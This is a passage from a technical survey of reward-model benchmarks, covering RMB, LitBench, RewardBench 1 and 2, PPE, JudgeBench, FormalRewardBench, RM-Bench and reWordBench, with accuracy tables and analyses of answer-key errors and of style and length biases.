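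RMB accuracy is therefore only an indirect measure of agreement with people. Suppose a reward model scores 80% on helpfulness pairs and its errors are unrelated to those of GPT-4 Turbo. It agrees with a person when both match the label or both contradict it:

$$0.80 \times 0.754 + 0.20 \times 0.246 \approx 0.65$$

This is close to the accuracy of good reward models on PPE. If the errors are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

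RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a reward model must score the best response higher than each of two or more worse ones.

| Model | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a prompted judge | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 62.7% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
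| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 65.3% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 56.1% |

Most of the drop in scores from pairs to best-of-N comes from the stricter format. Squaring Starling's pairwise score of 77.4%, to account for two comparisons, gives 59.9%, almost exactly its best-of-N score on helpfulness. Eurus has the best helpfulness scores in the table but the worst best-of-N score on harmlessness. Among the ten leading models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness also tended to conflict, with a correlation of −0.57. On some sex-related scenarios, some models exceeded 70% and others did worse than chance. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

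Liu and colleagues report overall RMB scores of 74.5% to 89.3% for their eight models. The highest score is well above the rate at which people agreed with the labels, so that model matches GPT-4 Turbo's judgments very closely, but not necessarily human ones.

Some papers report averages over all four tests and others report accuracy on pairs alone, so their figures aren't always comparable. Wang and colleagues' column for pairwise accuracy lists 78.0% for one of their diffusion models and 64.6% for ArmoRM, an older model trained on the same data. But 64.6% is ArmoRM's average over all four tests in Zhou and colleagues' results. Its average on pairs alone is 72.5%, which reduces the gap from 13.4 points to 5.5.

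### Creative writing

Stories have no correct answer, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares them by upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. Every story in the benchmark had at least 10 upvotes, and the upvote counts in each pair differed by at least 25%. The story with more upvotes had to be the later one, so that it hadn't won by being visible for longer. Because 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, the researchers removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner. This left 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years.

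A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this data, matched the upvotes 78% of the time. A model trained to output only a verdict did equally well, but one that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict reached 72%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on more than a million pairs that were not balanced for length, leveled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

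Fein and colleagues then applied the 8-billion-parameter scalar model to machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. These pairs had the largest score differences available, so 57% is a sharp drop from 78%. The stories may have been similar in quality, or the model may have learned what appeals to Reddit users in particular. Fein and colleagues note that these users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that its reward model for stories did well overall but was less accurate on pairs in which language models had written both, possibly because it was poor at identifying the best of several good, similar stories.

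General-purpose reward models do worse on writing than on ordinary requests. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 73.4% to 79.1% on HelpSteer3, a general set of human preferences, but 57.4% to 69.8% on the writing benchmark LitBench and 52.8% to 59.2% on 1,959 writing pairs with votes from LMArena users. Li and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter generative reward model, partly on LitBench's training pairs. It reached 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on the LMArena writing pairs, up from 67.0% and 59.6% before training.

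Chinese writing preferences are similarly hard to predict. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a scalar reward model trained to predict them scored 64.7% on cultural and creative writing and 62.8% on lifestyle copywriting. An updated version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored about 56% on both, but 94.3% on RewardBench, a widely used test of chat, safety and reasoning. A score above 90% on a mixed benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model can predict which writing people will prefer.

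### Individual users' preferences

A scalar reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response gives every user the same ranking, so it must be wrong for some users whenever their preferences differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how often reward models pick the response that suits a particular user.

| Reward model | Art and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
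|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model beats the 20-billion-parameter model in all three areas, so size alone doesn't guarantee better results. Models without information about the user still do better than chance, which the paper attributes to overlap between personal and general preferences. The paper also reports near-perfect accuracy for an oracle, a reference for the best achievable score, which suggests that contradictory labels aren't the main obstacle.

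Models built for personalization can score much higher on some tests. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 93.8% on CCAT and 94.6% on CMCC, and that existing scalar models did poorly on personal preferences. The labels in these two sets must contain far less disagreement than Chatbot Arena votes for a model to predict them this well, so the results don't show that personalization would help as much with Arena votes.

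A higher score after fitting a model to one user might reflect tastes that most people share as well as that user's own. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the two by scoring each user's held-out pairs twice, once with weights fitted to that user and once with weights fitted to another user chosen at random. If the user's own weights scored 70% and the other user's 66%, personalization would account for only 4 of the 20 points above chance.

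### Languages other than English

Nearly half of PPE's prompts are not in English, but its overall accuracy figures combine all languages. The most common multilingual test, M-RewardBench, contains no new votes. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that it was made by professional translators, who translated RewardBench into 22 languages, and that people checked the results. Because each language has the same pairs of responses, researchers can see whether a reward model ranks a pair differently in Turkish and in English. The translations also keep the original answer key, which may not match what Turkish speakers would prefer.

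Training on several languages helps reward models on multilingual benchmarks. *mR3* (2025) introduces generative reward models. The best, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85.0% across English and multilingual benchmarks, 4.2 points more than a multilingual model with 49 billion parameters. Comparable models trained only on English scored highest on the English RewardBench but scored lower on the multilingual sets.

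Accuracy can also vary between widely spoken European languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tests an implicit reward model trained in English. Such a model derives its scores from how preference training changed a language model's probabilities. The model ranked 71% of pairs correctly in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. Translating the responses into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable, possibly because translation distorted the text.

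The Skywork model from *Writing-Zero* scored 90.8% on M-RewardBench but only about 56% on the Chinese writing preferences. Part of that gap exists because writing is hard to judge in any language. Separating this difficulty from the effect of language would require native speakers to vote on the same kinds of task in each language.

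## Benchmarks scored against verified answers

Unlike creative writing, math problems and programming tasks have correct answers, so a benchmark can use correctness in place of votes. Reward models that are nearly perfect on the oldest major benchmark of this kind do little better than guessing on parts of some newer ones. Much of the difference appears to come from how closely the wrong answers resemble the right ones.

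### The first RewardBench

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024. It has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists the benchmark's four domains as Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Most of the material came from existing datasets. According to Frick and colleagues, it includes hand-checked comparisons of chatbot answers, correct programs alongside buggy versions, and requests that a chatbot should refuse alongside requests that it should answer.

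Top scores are now too high to distinguish good reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists seven scalar reward models that score 94.6% to 98.9% on Chat and 91.9% to 97.3% on Reasoning. Their scores vary widely only on Chat-Hard, which includes responses that subtly miss the instruction, where they range from 76.5% to 89.7%. The best model from Liu and colleagues averages 97.8% over all four domains.

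These figures overstate how well reward models recognize correct answers. The math pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset widely used for training, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues suspect in *JudgeBench* (2024) that this overlap inflated the scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the design favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on seven newer tests and found that those scoring above 90% on RewardBench did not consistently outperform those scoring near 80%. Of the top 20, 16 had the same starting model or very similar training data.

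### Building RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released a successor in 2025 and published it in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where it is listed on the poster page as *RewardEval*. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models.

| Domain | Prompts | Incorrect responses | Check on the answer key |
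|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a stated rule | Program |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary mistakes | Majority vote, then manual review of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o with rubrics, then manual review of half |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different prompt | Manual review of the method only |
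| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Manual review |

For factuality, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses and responses from language models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones for each item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. At least one model was wrong on each discarded item, unless the item had no single accurate response, so the two models' average error rate before filtering was probably at least 15%. Any item on which both models made the same mistake is still in the benchmark.

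For precise instructions, the researchers added a rule to each prompt and wrote short programs to check whether responses followed it. A response can follow the rule and still be poor, so all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. The researchers also dropped rules that forced bad writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

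The math prompts range from middle-school geometry to college calculus and chemistry. Several language models answered each prompt five times, and the most common answer became the provisional correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B then marked which responses matched it. Neither step was reliable enough alone, so the researchers checked every item by hand.

Each safety item has one response that correctly declines at least part of the request and three that comply. GPT-4o graded the responses against written rubrics, and the researchers left out contested categories, such as subjective questions. Because the correct response always declines, a reward model could score well on these items by favoring refusals in general. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including requests that a chatbot shouldn't refuse.

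For Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and responses to the rewritten prompt were used as the incorrect answers. Some of these responses may still answer the original prompt acceptably, since nobody reviewed every item.

The answer keys for precise instructions and math are the most trustworthy of the six. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it might seem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

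### Scores on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues reported the first four rows and the last row below in 2025. Liu and colleagues added the others later that year.

| Model | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 69.9% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 76.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 96.4% | 76.5% |
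| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9% | 69.9% | 81.3% | 88.3% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 62.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (generative) | 54.4% | 72.7% | 87.2% | 90.1% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 84.1% |
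| The same, with additional training pairs | 67.8% | 83.1% | 87.9% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 55.3% | 81.1% | 65.7% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The stricter best-of-4 format probably causes more than half of that drop. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.1% on the older benchmark's pairs. If it were equally accurate against each of three incorrect responses, with independent errors, it would get 0.931³, or about 81%, of best-of-4 items right. Its actual average is 73.1%, so on this estimate the format accounts for 12 of the 20 lost points and harder material for the other 8.

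Scores vary much more between domains than between models. The first four models score 88% to 96% on safety but only 37% to 43% on precise instructions. Guessing would give 25%, and a best-of-4 score of 42% corresponds to about 75% on pairs, so these models can detect broken rules, but not reliably. A program can easily check a rule such as avoiding the letter u, but the rule has little to do with the qualities that usually decide a preference. Differences between models in the smaller domains call for caution because the margins of error are large. For example, three models score 69.9% on math, or 128 of 183 items, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

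Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter V2 models were trained on the same data and score almost equally on math, but the Llama-based one leads by 17 points on precise instructions. A better starting model or leaked test pairs could explain this gap, as they could its lead on PPE votes.

The highest average in the table is 86.5%, and a benchmark database at Stanford lists the test by Malik and colleagues as not saturated, with results for 188 models. Some later scores are not comparable with those in the table because *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out Ties, and *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only math and safety and converts the items to pairs.

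### Correct and incorrect answers from one model

For the correctness half of PPE, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model, so that style would reveal little about which were correct. They used four models and took the prompts from five existing tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (precise instructions). Each test's own checker marked the responses. The researchers then dropped most prompts that a model had answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, which left 2,555. For each remaining prompt, they drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

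| Predictor | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 70% | 57% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 as a prompted judge | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
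| Length-only rule | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

The Skywork model scored 96.7% on the math and code questions in the first RewardBench's Reasoning section, but 70% on MATH and 52% on MBPP-Plus. On code, the length-only rule was right 31% of the time, so choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Of the trained reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, only OffsetBias did better than that.

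No trained reward model exceeded 59% on GPQA, and the best prompted judge reached 63%. Lucky guesses may partly explain these low scores. GPQA questions have four options, so a language model that can solve 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest will get 40% right on average, and half of its correct answers will be guesses. A reward model that could solve the questions itself would still choose the correct guesses, but one that scored only the quality of the reasoning would do no better than chance on them.

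Later scores on PPE's correctness half are higher. In Liu and colleagues' tests of V2 models with 8 billion parameters, the Qwen-based model averaged 75.1%, and the two Llama-based models averaged 83.4% and 87.2%.

JudgeBench uses a similar design with harder questions, taken from college-level exams, logic puzzles, math competitions and programming contests. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and built 350 pairs from the responses.

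| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 76.8% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 67.3% | 82.1% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with additional training pairs | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 81.7% |
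| GPT-4o as a prompted judge | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| o3-mini as a prompted judge, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini as a prompted judge, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

The last column weights each category by its number of pairs. Liu and colleagues give unweighted averages, which put their best model at 83.4%, behind o3-mini at high effort at 86.2%. With weighting, the two are about level, because the unweighted average counts the 42 coding pairs, all of which o3-mini judged correctly, as much as the 154 knowledge pairs.

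Comparisons between reward models and prompted judges also depend on how the test is scored. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to a prompted judge twice, once in each order, and gave no credit if its two choices contradicted each other. A judge that guessed each time would score about 25%, whereas a reward model that assigned random scores would get 50%. This rule partly explains reward models' lead over GPT-4o in 2024.

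Recognizing a correct answer was about as hard as producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and picked the correct response in 56.6% of the pairs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Results varied by subject. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of the coding pairs, while both models were better at judging math answers than at solving math problems.

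### Subtle factual errors

Reward models catch deliberate factual errors more easily than ordinary ones. Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the RewardBench 2 factuality set, and the hardest one took all its incorrect responses from ordinary output. That version would have had too few items, so they used a mixture in which a little over half of the items contain deliberate errors. Factuality scores on RewardBench 2 are therefore probably higher than they would be for the mistakes a policy makes during training. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the builders of RM-Bench also made the incorrect answers in its chat pairs by adding factual errors to correct ones.

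Anthropic's main reward model from 2022 ranked 86% of pairs correctly on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on which people averaged 75%. But it was wrong with high confidence on three pairs, and in each of them the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one was polished and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a fluent but false explanation of the Electoral College far above an apology and a suggestion to try Google. The false explanation claimed to draw on a web search, but it put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The real figures are 538 and 270.

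The example was unusual in that people wrote both responses, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Some users might also find a mostly sound explanation with wrong numbers more useful than no answer, so the result depends on an answer key that prioritizes honesty.

A scalar reward model has little chance of catching such an error, because it can't look anything up or work through a calculation in writing. It can notice that 270 is wrong only if its network has stored the right figure and connects it to this sentence. When labelers don't check facts, a reward model trained on their choices learns to rely on visible qualities like fluency, detail and a confident tone, which one false number in a long answer barely changes.

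If this explanation is right, more written reasoning should help most with errors that a model can detect by reasoning. JudgeBench results fit that prediction. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning questions and 17 on coding, but by less than 5 on knowledge. Math accuracy, which was already high, rose by less than 4 points.

Results for generative reward models are mixed. On factuality in RewardBench 2, LMUnit scores 87.2%, about the same as the best scalar model, which has a ninth as many parameters. J1-Llama-70B, another generative model, averages 72.9% on the correctness half of PPE, and combining 32 of its written assessments raises this only to 73.7%. The combined score beats the best scalar model of 2024 but not the Qwen-based V2 model, which scores 75.1%. When a generative model writes an assessment from memory, it can repeat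 a false belief instead of correcting it.

Stored knowledge may matter more. The best scalar model from Liu and colleagues reached 79.9% on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, 12 points above o3-mini at high effort. They attribute their gains on factuality to the size and variety of their training data. The score may also be high because that data included some of the questions in the knowledge pairs, which come from a public test.

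Liu and colleagues also tested giving tools to the people labeling training pairs, rather than to the reward model. Labelers had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. In a small-scale comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with tools raised it to 74.2. These averages cover many skills, so they don't show how much of the gain was in judging facts. A reward model trained this way can benefit from what labelers looked up, but it can't check a new claim when it scores a response.

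### Code and formal proof

Running a program against tests is the most direct way to check it, but good tests are scarce. Researchers therefore also train generative reward models to predict, without running any programs, which one would pass. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) measures how well this works on competition problems in Python, C++ and Java. Each item has two to five programs by one language model, and exactly one passes every test. The wrong programs pass less than half of the tests in the easy sets and 70% to 90% in the hard set. With about 25 tests per problem, a wrong program in the hard set may fail only three.

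Guessing would score 32.1%, because the items are evenly divided among the four list lengths. One model trained to answer without written reasoning reached only 38.8% on new problems of the easy type. Writing out reasoning first was of little help to models with 1.5 billion parameters but essential for models with 14 billion, especially on the hard set. *RM-OPD* also uses Themis-CodeRewardBench, another 2026 benchmark for code.

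Proofs in the formal language Lean can be checked by a program with near certainty, but a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero as a worthless one. A reward model could give partial credit. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, test whether models can recognize valid proofs at all, using 250 pairs based on olympiad-style problems. They had Claude Opus 4.5 create the flawed versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

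| Model | Python in place of Lean | Misleading comments | One small change | Long flawed proof | Typical prover mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 as a prompted judge | 72% | 52% | 46% | 60% | 50% |
| Selene-1-70B | 96% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| LMUnit-72B | 94% | 24% | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 100% | 34% | 28% | 2% | 12% |

A model had to choose the valid proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The last three models are judges trained on preference data. They nearly always reject Python, which they can do by recognizing the language, but score below 25% on the last two kinds of error. LMUnit-72B averages 36.8% over all 250 pairs, despite its strong results on RewardBench 2.

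Choices that change with the order explain only part of these low scores. CompassJudger-14B chose the same proof in both orders for 76.0% of pairs, consistently choosing the valid proof in 35.2% of all pairs and the invalid one in 40.8%. Models built specifically to write Lean proofs did no better, and the best scored 24.4%. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training on correct proofs teaches a model little about finding errors. They didn't test scalar reward models, so how those would do is unknown.

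The answer key is unusually reliable. For every kind of error except Python, Lean accepted the correct proof and rejected the flawed one. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not match the problem its author had in mind. That is a serious weakness when a proof is supposed to answer the original problem, but it doesn't affect which of two proofs of the same statement is valid.

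### Errors in the answer keys

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the best reward models most. If 5% of the labels in a set of pairs are reversed at random, a reward model that is truly 95% accurate scores 90.5%, while one that is 60% accurate scores 59%. Errors at that rate can't explain scores near 60% on PPE and JudgeBench, but they could hide further progress among the strongest models.

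Automatic math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a 500-problem version of MATH and accepted no incorrect ones. If PPE's checker had the same error rate and half of the responses were correct, about 9% of the responses it marked wrong would be correct. Both responses would then be correct in about 9% of the math pairs. A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would match the label on only about half of those pairs, and would score about 95% overall. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

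While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checks had marked some correct responses wrong because of formatting, which would have let a judge succeed by spotting the odd format. They had GPT-4o-mini grade every response as well and removed those that the two methods graded differently.

Unit tests more often make the opposite error and pass faulty programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests for MBPP accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests also reject some working code. To limit both kinds of error, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests, on a collection of earlier submissions, had accepted more than 90% of the correct programs and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones.

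Reference answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi give error rates of 11% for the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K. The first RewardBench drew on PRM800K for its math pairs and on an extension of HumanEval for its code pairs. *RM-OPD* reports 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs. If a fifth of the math labels were wrong, a reward model that was always right would match the benchmark's labels on about 94% of all these pairs, yet some reward models score 97% on Reasoning. RewardBench's labels may have fewer errors than PRM800K's, since PRM800K grades single steps and RewardBench compares whole solutions. Or reward models may have learned some of the same errors from their training data.

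## Controlled tests of length, style and wording

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks answers correctly, but not what causes its errors. When a long wrong answer scores above a short correct one, the model may have missed the mistake, or it may have rewarded the length more than it penalized the mistake. Researchers separate these explanations with controlled tests, in which they hold the content fixed, change one surface feature, and see whether the ranking changes.

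Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RM-Bench*. The scalar reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly said that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

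### RM-Bench

RM-Bench applies this idea to about 1,300 prompts in chat, math, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, usually both from the same language model, GPT-4o. For math and code, the researchers sampled several responses and used reference answers or unit tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to put factual errors into correct answers, and people checked both versions. Some safety prompts are harmful requests, which the correct response declines. Others only sound harmful, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response answers them.

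The researchers then produced every response in three styles. GPT-4o's usual output is detailed and uses Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to get a detailed plain version, and then summarize that version to get a concise one. Correct chat answers average 423 tokens (words or word fragments) with Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise style. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

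| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In normal comparisons, the correct and incorrect responses have the same style. In easy comparisons, the correct response has the more attractive style, and in hard ones the incorrect response does. Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team ran the same test in 2025 on their own and other reward models.

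| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
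| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with additional training pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B's accuracy drops from 92.2% on easy pairs to 47.8% on hard ones, which is below chance. Its scores must still partly reflect correctness, because a reward model that scored only style would get almost every hard pair wrong. Accuracy is also lower in some domains than overall. On hard pairs, the first Skywork model in the table scored 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, so it rated a longer or better formatted wrong solution above the right one about 70% of the time.

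Most reward models favor the detailed and formatted versions, but SOLAR, a chat model used as an implicit reward model, tends to favor the plainer ones and does better on hard pairs than on easy pairs.

A rough calculation compares the effects of style and correctness. It assumes that correctness adds a fixed amount to a response's score, that the more attractive style adds another fixed amount, and that the remaining score difference between the two responses is normally distributed. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the three accuracies fit a correctness bonus of about 0.70 standard deviations and a style bonus of about 0.74. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the bonuses are about 1.54 and 0.39. These values reproduce all six accuracies to within about 1 point.

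On this estimate, roughly 70% of the recovery on hard pairs comes from better recognition of correct answers and 30% from a smaller style bonus. If test questions had leaked into the training data, that would also look like better recognition. The Qwen-based V2 model of the same size scores 16 points lower on hard pairs and is also well behind on other benchmarks.

Generative reward models had also improved by 2025. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 83.9% over the three levels, compared with 65% to 75% for the older scalar models that the Skywork team tested. The Qwen-based V2 model, which is scalar and a quarter of the size, averaged 82.6%.

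RM-Bench doesn't isolate style perfectly. In chat, the incorrect detailed answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher is slightly biased toward the wrong answer even in the normal comparisons. GPT-4o's summaries might also drop the detail that made an answer wrong. The Markdown version is GPT-4o's original output while the other two are rewrites, so some of the apparent style effect could be a preference for unedited text.

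### reWordBench

A second kind of test changes the wording of a whole test item in ways that should not affect the ranking. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to pairs from the first RewardBench. Some are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typos, paraphrases by another language model, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A few target one domain, for example by renaming all the variables in a program. The researchers tested seven scalar and three generative reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench.

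In RewardBench's math pairs, every correct solution happens to present its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and every incorrect one presents it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues' most revealing change was to swap the two formats while leaving the mathematics alone. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so at least a fifth of its rankings had depended on the format. The near-perfect Reasoning scores that many reward models achieve on RewardBench therefore partly measure how well they recognize the format of the correct answers.

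Some of the other changes were meant to mislead the model. In one, the researchers added the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the incorrect one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but a reader might reasonably take them as a warning, so errors on this test are easier to excuse. Milder changes also lowered accuracy. In a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, paraphrasing alone reduced accuracy by about 5 points on chat and reasoning and 12 on safety.

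All the models tested, of every size and type, were brittle, but in different ways. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes barely affected rankings but shifted scores greatly, which could still disrupt reinforcement learning.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues extended this kind of test to programs in 2026. One of *Aletheia*'s test sets contains 18,000 items in which they used known biases of prompted judges to make incorrect programs look better or correct ones look worse. A generative reward model with 14 billion parameters was competitive overall with one trained by full reinforcement learning, though its training method cost less than a fifth as much. Full reinforcement learning was worth the extra cost only for the best possible results on altered programs and on programs from stronger language models.

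### Length

Length is the best-studied surface feature, and how much people favor longer responses varies by dataset. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that picks the longer response. Where the rule applied, it matched 52% of human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 70% in MT-Bench, a much smaller set judged mostly by graduate students.

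In PPE, the length-only rule of Frick and colleagues matches 60% of the votes but averages only 46% on verified answers. The longer program is usually wrong on coding tasks, but on other tasks the rule scores close to 50%, so length there is almost no help in predicting correctness. A reward model that favors longer answers can therefore match more votes without getting better at identifying correct answers, and it can even get worse.

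Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how a slight bias in the data can dominate a reward model's scores. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models as reward models on three datasets, then measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

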